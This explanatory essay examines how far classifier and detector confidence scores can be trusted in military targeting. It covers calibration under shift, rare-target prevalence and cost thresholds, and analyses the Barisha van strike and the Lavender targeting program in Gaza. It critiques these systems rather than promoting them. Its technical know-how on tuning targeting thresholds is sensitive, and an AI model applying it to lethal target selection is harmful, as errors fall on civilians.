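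Overconfidence is still common elsewhere. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and the language model Llama 3 were best calibrated early in training. Their calibration then got worse while accuracy rose slowly. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 ended with an ECE of 9.2 per cent. *MUSE* (2026), a model that recognises activity from millimetre-wave radio signals, was overconfident on all four of its datasets until temperature scaling cut the ECE by 45 to 70 per cent. In *Safety-Flag*, all six general-purpose language models were overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

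A model's age therefore doesn't reveal whether its scores are too high or too low. That depends on the training method and data, and the only way to find out is to test the model on images like those it will classify in use. All the figures above come from civilian data. For military-type data, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares temperature scaling and other corrections on MSTAR, and warns that calibration on radar images is especially hard when training data are scarce. MSTAR's background bias also limits what can be concluded from this comparison.

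### Detectors answer two questions with one number

Because a detector has to find an object as well as classify it, its score may mix the answers to both questions.

In YOLOv7, one of a widely used family of detectors, the score is the product of two numbers. One is the model's confidence that a box contains an object, and the other is its confidence in the class if there is one, as *Computer Vision based Automated Quantification of Agricultural Sprayers Boom Displacement* (2025) explains. Take two boxes with the label "tank":

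| | Something is here | It is a tank, if something is here | Score on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Box B | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Box A almost certainly contains an object, but it could well be a truck rather than a tank. Box B may show only a bush, but if it does contain an object, that object is very probably a tank. An analyst would look for different things in the two images, but the screen shows 0.60 for both. Other detectors produce a single output per class that combines whether an object is present with what it is, so even the developers can't see the two parts separately.

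Testers usually also require the box to overlap the true outline by a minimum amount, commonly half of the total area the two cover. A box that contains the whole tank plus twice its area in shadow has an overlap of one third, so it counts as an error even though the label is right. For this reason *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared cameras, describes a detector's confidence as entangled with how well it places the box.

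The calibration test is also different for detectors. According to *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), the detection version of ECE compares the score with precision, the share of boxes that are correct. It leaves out missed objects, because an object without a box has no score. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and the detector draws 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.90, of which 45 are correct. Its calibration is perfect by this measure, even though it has missed 55 tanks. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLO models had the lowest calibration error of the five detectors tested on driving scenes, but that result covers only the boxes the models drew.

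An empty screen therefore does not give a measured probability that the ground is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive such a probability from the scores of two ordinary detectors. For test regions of one fixed size, the ECE was 0.99 without correction and 0.54 after temperature scaling. Platt scaling, a correction with two adjustable numbers, reduced it to 0.002, but on regions of other sizes the error returned to about its original level. A large area has more places to hide a tank than a small one, and the detectors' scores do not reflect this.

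Operators can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this increases false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a detector's threshold separately for each condition so that it would miss no more than about 20 per cent of objects on average. This resulted in between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. They note that "a miss leaves no trace at run time", so the operator sees the false alarms but not the misses.

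### Other meanings of "confidence"

A confidence score of 0.90 is not the model's overall accuracy. The classifier in the first table was right 76 per cent of the time, but it gave half of its labels a score of about 0.95.

A confidence score is also different from a statistical confidence interval, which expresses how precisely a sample estimates a quantity. In the top band of that table, 450 of 500 labels were correct, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the band's accuracy runs from about 87 to 93 per cent. Testing more images would narrow the interval but would not change the score on any particular image.

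Intelligence analysts use "confidence" in another sense. In US practice, "high confidence" in a judgement describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind it, and the analyst states separately how likely the event is. An analyst might want a second source, such as an intercepted radio call, before claiming high confidence that a tank is in the wood, whereas a classifier can give a score of 0.99 based on one blurred frame.

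A score also depends on how specific the label is. Davis gives the hypothetical example of a model that labels a car a Toyota sedan with 61 per cent confidence. Its confidence rises to 84 per cent for "sedan" and 98 per cent for "car", because the score for a broader class includes the scores for all the narrower classes within it. A system can likewise give "vehicle" a much higher score than "T-72" for the same image, but "vehicle" is less informative, and neither label indicates whether the people inside are fighters.

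### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, US aircraft struck a van on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maiming Barakat Ahmad Barakat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven had detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a parallel version for the monitoring group Airwars, attributes the disclosure of Maven's role to Manson's book.

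The US military denies harming civilians. According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent" by coming towards US forces. A military assessment in 2020 concluded that the men were a threat because they had not heeded warning shots. A pilot had also reported secondary explosions and taken them as a sign of weapons on board.

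Barakat told NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press and carried no weapons. NPR obtained the assessment and found that the warning shots had landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, that would have left the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The assessment could not establish what had exploded. The military's own analyst had recommended compiling an intelligence file on who the men were, but the military found no record that anyone had done so.

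Nobody disputes that the object was a vehicle. If Maven labelled it one, the label was correct, and a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 would have been justified. But the score would have measured only confidence in that label. Whether the strike was lawful depended on who was in the van, what they were doing and what the soldiers could reasonably believe about them, and a vehicle detector has no class for any of that. US Central Command told NPR that a second review would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*, 2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

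## Why can the score stay high when the classifier is wrong?

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at a slant, then several missiles in data from a second sensor almost directly overhead. Simpson said that on the second set the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He said it did badly because it had been trained on the wrong data.

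The Air Force published no data from the test, and the remark is ambiguous. It may mean that the average confidence score was about 0.90. In that case the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least about 0.65, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy of 0.25. Or it may mean that the program had been right 90 per cent of the time in earlier tests, in which case we would know nothing about its scores. In later coverage, HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly called the figure a "90% confidence interval" and the missile surface-to-air. Military Times wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test.

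The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the cause of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. A fall of that size is plausible, because radar classifiers lose about as much accuracy when the viewing angle changes a lot. Research on civilian images shows that confidence scores can stay high while accuracy falls sharply.

### The score measures distance from a boundary

Between any two classes a classifier has a boundary, made up of the inputs for which the two raw outputs are equal. With only two classes, softmax reduces to:

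score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is the winning class's raw output minus the other's. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a gap of 2.5 gives 0.92. The score therefore depends on which side of the boundary an input lies on and how far it is from the boundary. The formula does not account for whether the training data contained anything similar to the input.

Suppose a classifier separates cars from buses by length alone. Its training set contained cars 4 to 5 metres long and buses 10 to 12 metres long, and it learned to make its raw output for "bus" minus its raw output for "car" equal to the length in metres minus 8.

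| Object | Length | Bus's lead | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.5 m | −3.5 | Car | 0.97 |
| Short bus | 10 m | 2 | Bus | 0.88 |
| Long bus | 12 m | 4 | Bus | 0.98 |
| Railway carriage | 25 m | 17 | Bus | Over 0.9999 |

The railway carriage gets a higher score than any real bus because it is further from the decision boundary. Nothing in training taught the classifier that buses are at most about 12 metres long.

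The same thing can happen with three classes. In the first worked example, raw outputs of 4.0 for tank, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for bus gave the tank a score of 0.90. Doubling them to 8.0, 3.0 and 1.0 raises the score to 0.99, and tripling them raises it to 0.999, with no new evidence about the vehicle. In a simple network without constant terms, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the raw outputs. Developers usually standardise brightness before classification, which limits this effect, but other changes in an image can also enlarge the outputs.

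### What happens far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the railway carriage is an example of a general problem. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers use such units. The proof has three steps:

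1. Each unit is either passing its number on or returning zero. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.
2. Take any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, the input eventually enters one region and stays there.
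3. Within that region, each raw output changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its score approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because the gap still grows without limit when divided by a fixed number. For the same reason, raising the threshold doesn't reliably filter out such inputs. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

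Experiments suggest that image classifiers can also give high scores to meaningless inputs. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each of four networks gave it a score of 0.999, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. At least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images still scored above 0.95.

Unrelated photographs gave less extreme results. One network had learned ten classes of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its average score was 0.95 on test images from that collection, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms. It had no class for house numbers or classrooms, so every label it gave those pictures was wrong. Its average scores on them were lower than on the test images, but still far above the 0.10 that an even split among ten classes would give.

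The team then trained the network to score every class equally when shown noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This lowered the average confidence score to 0.26 on house numbers but left it at about 0.75 on classrooms. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, the average stayed at 0.76. An unlisted armoured vehicle looks much more like a listed one than like noise, so this training would probably do little to lower its score.

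Most shifts in military use are milder than a switch to random noise or pictures of house numbers. When a tank appears in snow, the network may still find some of the patterns it associates with a class, but those patterns may not belong to the vehicle. Shaya cites work by Heiligers and Huizing on a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on the radar collection MSTAR but relied on background clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Familiar ground could therefore lead such a network to give a wrong label a high score.

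### Does every shift spoil calibration?

Scores can stay reliable when conditions change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* shows that under covariate shift, such as the arrival of snow, calibration stays the same exactly when the average true probability of the predicted class, among all images that receive a given score, is the same as before.

In an earlier example, labels scored 0.80 were correct 95 per cent of the time on open ground and 65 per cent in woodland, with half the vehicles in each. If the unit moves and three quarters of the labels with that score now come from woodland, overall accuracy for those labels falls from 80 to 72.5 per cent. The classifier is no worse in either kind of terrain, but a score of 0.80 is now too high. If the unit instead moves to a desert and a town where labels scored 0.80 happen to average 80 per cent correct, the score is still calibrated.

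A developer can't count on such luck. The first large comparison of methods under shift was by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted the CIFAR-10 test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. This gave 80 distorted versions of the test set, on which they measured ECE:

| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
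|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on undistorted images, worked well for mild distortion, but in a quarter of the versions the expected calibration error (ECE) was still at least 0.18. On a set of advertising data, calibration was slightly worse with temperature scaling than without it.

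An ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained networks, did better under strong distortion. Training fixes each network's boundaries only near the training images, so the networks tend to disagree elsewhere. If three networks give "tank" scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the average is 0.71. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. But in a test on DNA sequences from both listed and unlisted bacteria, fewer than 65 per cent of the ensemble's labels with scores of 0.9 or more were correct.

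### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer results show that the effect of temperature scaling depends heavily on the data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report these figures for networks trained in the ordinary way:

| Shifted test images | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
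|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from different regions | 52.3 | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| Wildlife photographs from different cameras | 77.5 | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, distorted | 74.1 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, distorted | 24.3 | 0.258 | 0.362 |

In the last row, the correction increased the error. With accuracy at 24 per cent, scores that were too low could account for at most 0.243 of the error, so many of the corrected scores must have been too high. The most likely explanation is a temperature below 1, which suits a network that is underconfident on familiar images but also raises its scores on all other images.

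*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest civilian match to military satellite work. It compares 16 encoders, the parts of models that turn images into lists of numbers, with a simple classifier trained on top of each. On two collections of colour aerial and satellite images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under moderately heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 0.25 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs and 0.44 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images.

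Surprisingly, the specialised encoders did worse. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud changed these encoders' output less but removed just as much information about the class from it. The classifier on top therefore received numbers close to those for a clear image and computed a high score. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy across the models fell to 15 per cent, yet a filter based on scores would have let nearly every label through. Some of those images may have been impossible for anyone to classify, but their scores should then have been low.

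Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem. The ensembles probably failed because their members shared one unchanged encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained each network separately. If an armed force builds many classifiers on one foundation model, agreement among them could likewise be weak evidence that they are right. Another method roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Buyers may have no warning of these problems, because none of the 152 papers on such satellite models that the team checked reported a calibration measure.

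Adding radar, which penetrates cloud, doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested models that label each pixel using both optical and radar images. Several were overconfident in cloudy areas, although the confidence of the paper's own model stayed close to its observed accuracy.

The broadest recent study had more encouraging results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models built from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration, most of all when developers calibrated each model before averaging the outputs.

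For single models, the best step was to add a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the recalibration set. About one for every ten ordinary images worked well. They probably help by making the correction more cautious, which would also explain why they often made calibration worse on familiar images. More elaborate methods were less consistent. *Query2Uncertainty* reports better calibration from a correction based on how densely the training data cover the area around an input, but when Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method based on a similar idea, it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

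There is much less evidence from military-type data. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* describes the shift in its MSTAR comparison as "relatively modest" and simulates a larger one by shrinking the training set. This is a poor substitute for testing on a new scene, because the radar experiments on civilian vehicles showed that the amount of training data explains little of the loss on new scenes.

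### The search-and-rescue robots

A low calibration error can be misleading. The clearest example comes from *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026), which studied two search-and-rescue (SAR) models made for a four-legged robot that works in disaster areas. The robot is civilian, but the example is relevant because armed forces also use simulated images when real ones are scarce.

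The team used computer-generated images of a disaster arena and photographs of a physical version of the same arena. The test sets contained 52 simulated and 72 real images. One model, a terrain classifier, labels small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, from the YOLO family, outlines and labels areas of an image but leaves blank any area whose score is below the threshold.

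| Model | Images | Accuracy on labelled parts (%) | ECE | Share of pixels labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4 | 0.385 | Labels every test patch |
| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1 | 0.403 | Labels every test patch |
| YOLO | Simulated | 54.0 | 0.448 | 6.0 |
| YOLO | Real | 98.5 | 0.035 | 1.0 |

The terrain classifier was badly overconfident on both simulated and real images. On real images its average score was about 0.98, but only 58 per cent of its labels were correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly higher on real images than on simulated ones, but that difference could be due to chance once we account for the similarity between patches from the same image.

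The YOLO model labelled only a sixth as much of the scene, and the few areas it did label were easy ones. Accuracy and ECE both left out the other 99 per cent of pixels, so the model seems to have improved enormously. A tester who saw only those two figures would approve a model that had almost stopped working. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because it was already only 0.001. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* points out that recalibration can't fill in the blank areas either, because they have no score to correct.

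The 98.5 per cent figure also comes from very little labelled data. The test counted only pixels that were really grass, gravel or wood. One real image shown in the paper has labels on 44 per cent of its area. If it is among the 72 test images, it alone supplies more than half of all the labelled pixels.

The team then fitted three corrections (temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression) on other simulated images and applied them unchanged to the real ones. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that level and requires only that corrected scores never fall as the original scores rise.

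| Correction fitted in simulation | Terrain classifier, ECE on real images | YOLO, ECE on real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.073 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.248 |

All three corrections helped the terrain classifier. Isotonic regression cut its error by 82 per cent, and temperature scaling cut it slightly more. The corrections carried over because the classifier was similarly overconfident in both settings, with scores near 1 and accuracy near 60 per cent.

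For the YOLO model, temperature scaling made the error 18 times larger. In simulation, the model's labels were correct only about half the time, so the scaling lowered its scores sharply. On real images, the few remaining labels were nearly all correct, but their scaled scores averaged only about 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would have hidden many correct labels.

The team also tried conformal prediction, which replaces the single label with a set of possible classes chosen to include the right one in, say, 90 per cent of cases. The standard version gave every patch from the terrain classifier all five possible classes (the four terrains and a background class), which guarantees that the right answer is included but is useless. The classifier gave almost all its score to one class whether it was right or wrong, so the method could not separate sure cases from doubtful ones. An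 adaptive version included the right class 90.7 per cent of the time, with an average of 3.5 classes per set. However, it adjusts itself after each prediction according to whether the set contained the true class, and a unit in combat rarely gets that information so promptly.

### Scores can still rank errors, and local labels can correct them

A score that is wrong as a probability may still help identify which labels to doubt. Ovadia and colleagues found that labels with higher scores were still more often correct on moderately blurred photographs. On the advertising data, they split the Brier score into two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the scores separate different outcomes, and most of the deterioration came from calibration.

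The 1,000 invented labels from the earlier reliability test show why this matters. Suppose a change of season reduces accuracy in every band but leaves the order intact:

| Score | Labels | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 50 | 25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.075 to 0.30, so analysts should no longer read the 0.95 as a probability. But an analyst who checks the 200 labels with the lowest scores still finds 150 errors, compared with about 93 in a random 200. This advantage disappears if the shift is severe enough to push the scores of both correct and incorrect labels towards 1, as the heaviest cloud seems to have done with the satellite models.

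If higher scores still go with higher accuracy, developers can use labels from the new conditions to correct the scores. If analysts verify 100 objects in each score band, their accuracy figures will typically be within about five percentage points of the true values. The developers can then replace 0.95 with roughly 0.70, 0.80 with 0.45 and 0.60 with 0.25. The analysts need to choose the objects at random, because checking only the vehicles that are easy to identify would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

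The unit may not welcome correct scores. In this example, no band reaches 0.80 after recalibration, so a system that shows only labels above that threshold would show none. The unit then has to accept labels that are wrong 30 per cent of the time or stop relying on the classifier until someone retrains it.

Recalibration also leaves the underlying errors in place, so a detector that misses half the tanks in fog will still miss them after its scores have been corrected. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuzucu and others on street scenes with added fog. Isotonic regression improved a detector's calibration, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. In detectors that first propose possible objects and then classify them, a missed object never reaches the second stage. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, show that improving the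 second stage alone can't make up for these misses.

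## What does a score mean when real targets are rare?

Prevalence is the share of examined objects that are real targets. When it falls, a classifier's flags can become far less likely to be correct, even though the classifier works as well as before.

A hypothetical classifier flags 90 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of all other objects. Its developers test it on 100,000 objects, half of them targets. A unit then uses it on 100,000 objects in a district where one in 1,000 is a target.

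| | Developers' test | District |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 50,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| Other objects | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Other objects flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 95% | 1.8% |

The error rates are the same in both columns, but the district has about a thousand times as many non-targets as targets. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent means that the classifier flags 5 per cent of non-targets, not that 5 per cent of its flags are false. The two figures are easy to confuse because they are almost equal in the test, but in the district 98 per cent of the flags are false.

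Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. It rises from 92.5 per cent in the test to 95 per cent in the district, because nearly everything there is a non-target and the classifier gets most non-targets right. A model that never flagged anything in the district would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

For half the flags in the district to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because a test on 1,000 non-targets would produce about one false flag on average and could easily produce none or three by chance.

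### Correcting the score

The correction for a new prevalence uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an object is a target equal the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the image) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often targets produce such an image than other objects do. A calibrated score already contains the prior odds of the data on which developers calibrated it. The correction takes those out and puts the new ones in:

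new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The test had equal numbers of targets and non-targets, so a score of 0.90 corresponded to odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a target. The district has one target for every 999 non-targets, which lowers the odds for the same score to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.009.

| Score where half are targets | Corrected for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.009 |
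| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 |

With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then divides each result by the sum of the results. This can change the label. Suppose the classifier that gave tank 0.90, truck 0.07 and bus 0.03 was trained on equal numbers of each, and the vehicles on a supply road are 1 per cent tanks, 89 per cent trucks and 10 per cent buses. The corrected scores are 0.12 for tank, 0.84 for truck and 0.04 for bus, so the label changes from "tank" to "truck".

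The formula needs calibrated scores, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* points out. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction, even though the error in the probability may grow or shrink. As a result, the errors that matter most when targets are rare are the hardest to find with a balanced test. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9999 to objects that should get 0.999. On the developers' balanced test, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no reliability diagram would reveal. In the district, the corrected score is 0.91 when it should be 0.50.

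The correction also assumes that each class looks as it did before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the illness produces the same signs. Snow on the tanks or a change in the mix of non-targets would break this assumption. If a tenth of the non-targets in the district are tractors, and the classifier flags 40 per cent of tractors, the overall false alarm rate rises from 5 to 8.5 per cent and precision falls to about 1 per cent. A test set in which half the objects are targets has seldom sampled the full variety of non-targets.

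Somebody also has to supply the new prevalence. A unit could try to infer it from the number of flags, using the known error rates:

prevalence = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

In the district, 5,085 flags out of 100,000 objects give the correct estimate of the target share, 0.001. But if the false alarm rate has risen to 5.1 per cent, the estimate more than doubles, and even with the right rate, chance typically shifts it by about 0.0008. More elaborate methods exist, including one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) for estimating class shares during use. It is hard to get an accurate estimate from any method that relies on the classifier's own output when false flags outnumber targets fifty to one.

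### A second look helps only if it can disagree

Bayes' theorem also shows how evidence adds up. A flag from this classifier has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18. Suppose the unit examines every flagged object again with an equally good and independent system, and keeps only the objects flagged each time:

| Flags in a row | Targets left | Other objects left | Chance of being a target |
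|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 85% |

Weak evidence can therefore become strong, though the unit has now discarded 27 of the 100 targets. A look that produces no flag multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, so if an object gets two flags and then no flag, the probability that it is a target falls from 24 to about 3 per cent.

"Independent" here means that, among objects of the same true class, those that fooled the first system are no more likely than the rest to fool the second. Two models trained on the same data rarely meet this condition. If every tracked vehicle in the training images was a tank, both models may learn that tracks mean a tank and flag the same tracked tractor. Suppose the second model flags 80 per cent of the first one's false alarms and 95 per cent of its true flags. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is 0.95 ÷ 0.80,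 or about 1.2, so the chance of a target rises from 1.8 per cent to 2.1 per cent instead of 24 per cent.

Frames of one video have the same weakness. A drone that films a tractor for a second at 30 frames a second records nearly the same picture 30 times, from the same angle and in the same light. Multiplying the odds by 18 for each frame, as if it were independent evidence, would make a tank seem practically certain by the fifth. Extra frames help against random noise, and they help more as the drone circles and the view changes. A second look is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first, as when a radar image or an intercepted radio call follows an optical image. Even then, the enemy may have built a decoy to fool both sensors.

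### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold can only reduce recall, the share of targets that the system flags. It usually raises precision, although not if the false alarms have the highest scores. These invented figures extend the district example:

| Threshold | Targets flagged, of 100 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| As before | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
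| High | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Very high | 40 | 20 | 67% |

Decision theory picks a row by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of acting on a non-target, M the cost of missing a target, and p the calibrated probability, corrected for prevalence, that the object is a target. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × M, so acting is cheaper when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

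The same label may be reliable enough to justify sending a drone but far from reliable enough to justify firing. If missing a target is 20 times as bad as wasting a drone flight, the unit should send a drone whenever p is above about 0.05, which corresponds to a score of 0.98 on the classifier's original scale. If attacking the wrong object is 99 times as bad as letting a target go, p must exceed 0.99 to justify firing, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.99999. No ordinary test set could show that a classifier's scores are reliable to that many decimal places.

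The rule is reasonable for flying hours and fuel, which can be measured in a common unit. For civilian deaths, setting the ratio of F to M means deciding how many escaped fighters are worth one dead civilian, and there is no accepted way to do that. The harm from an error also varies, since the same wrong label does more harm if the man is at home with his children.

The laws of war require judgements about each attack, not just a low average of harm. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and take all feasible precautions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A commander must then judge separately whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive compared with the military advantage of that attack, which requires an estimate of civilian deaths. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped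 develop the Israeli military's estimates, as saying that they were meant to reduce casualties by prompting a change of weapon, a warning or a cancelled strike. An estimate can do that if someone weighs it for each strike, but not if the acceptable level of civilian harm is set in advance for a whole category of targets.

### Lavender: what did the 90 per cent measure?

The best-known case of a threshold applied to people comes from press reporting. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program that rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The program learned the features of known operatives from surveillance data, then looked for those features in everyone else. A book by the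 commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features for a similar machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. The officers said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak.

A Lavender rating of 90 need not mean a 90 per cent chance that the person is a militant. Based on a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer, Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender or a closely related tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on confirmed cases and a large group whose status is unknown. The model learns how closely a person resembles the confirmed cases. Turning that resemblance into a probability requires knowing how common militants are in the unlabelled group and whether the confirmed ones are typical. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Woodcock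 and Rehak, Rehak likewise describes the rating as a statistical likeness converted to a scale of 1 to 100. Nobody has published a calibration test of the rating.

The reported 90 per cent accuracy is a precision, the share of people selected by Lavender who were correctly identified, so it already takes the rarity of militants into account. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that 90 per cent were correctly identified. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists.

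On the other reading, Lavender marked 90 per cent of militants and 10 per cent of everyone else. If 40,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants, it would have marked about 262,000 people, and only 14 per cent of them would have been militants. That result is far worse, but it doesn't fit the reports, because 262,000 is seven times the reported peak.

A precision of 90 per cent would imply 3,700 errors among 37,000 people only if the check and the list used the same threshold, and the officers said the threshold moved. One of them told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If a list of 20,000 people is 90 per cent correct, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 of whom 60 per cent are militants, precision for the whole list drops to 76 per cent. Rehak says that the military lowered the threshold to match the aircraft available. The cost rule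 gives no basis for doing so, because the number of idle aircraft is not evidence about anyone on the ground. But Woodcock and Rehak rely on the same journalism, so their account adds little independent support.

It is also unclear what counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the check as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing, which is a different standard. One source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, or the same surveillance records, they could have confirmed Lavender's mistakes. Sampling error is a small problem by comparison, since with 300 people in the sample it would be about three percentage points either way.

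Even a correct match might lead to the wrong person. The officers said that the most common error arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If a number had a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a militant, and the militant had a 90 per cent chance of still carrying the phone, the chance of finding him with it would be 81 per cent.

The officers said that for junior targets, the only remaining check on identity took about 20 seconds and established that the person was a man. This could add little, because it would remove only the women who had been wrongly marked. If half of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would raise precision from 90 to about 95 per cent. If four in five were men, which seems more likely given that the list picked up police officers and operatives' relatives, it would raise precision to only 92 per cent.

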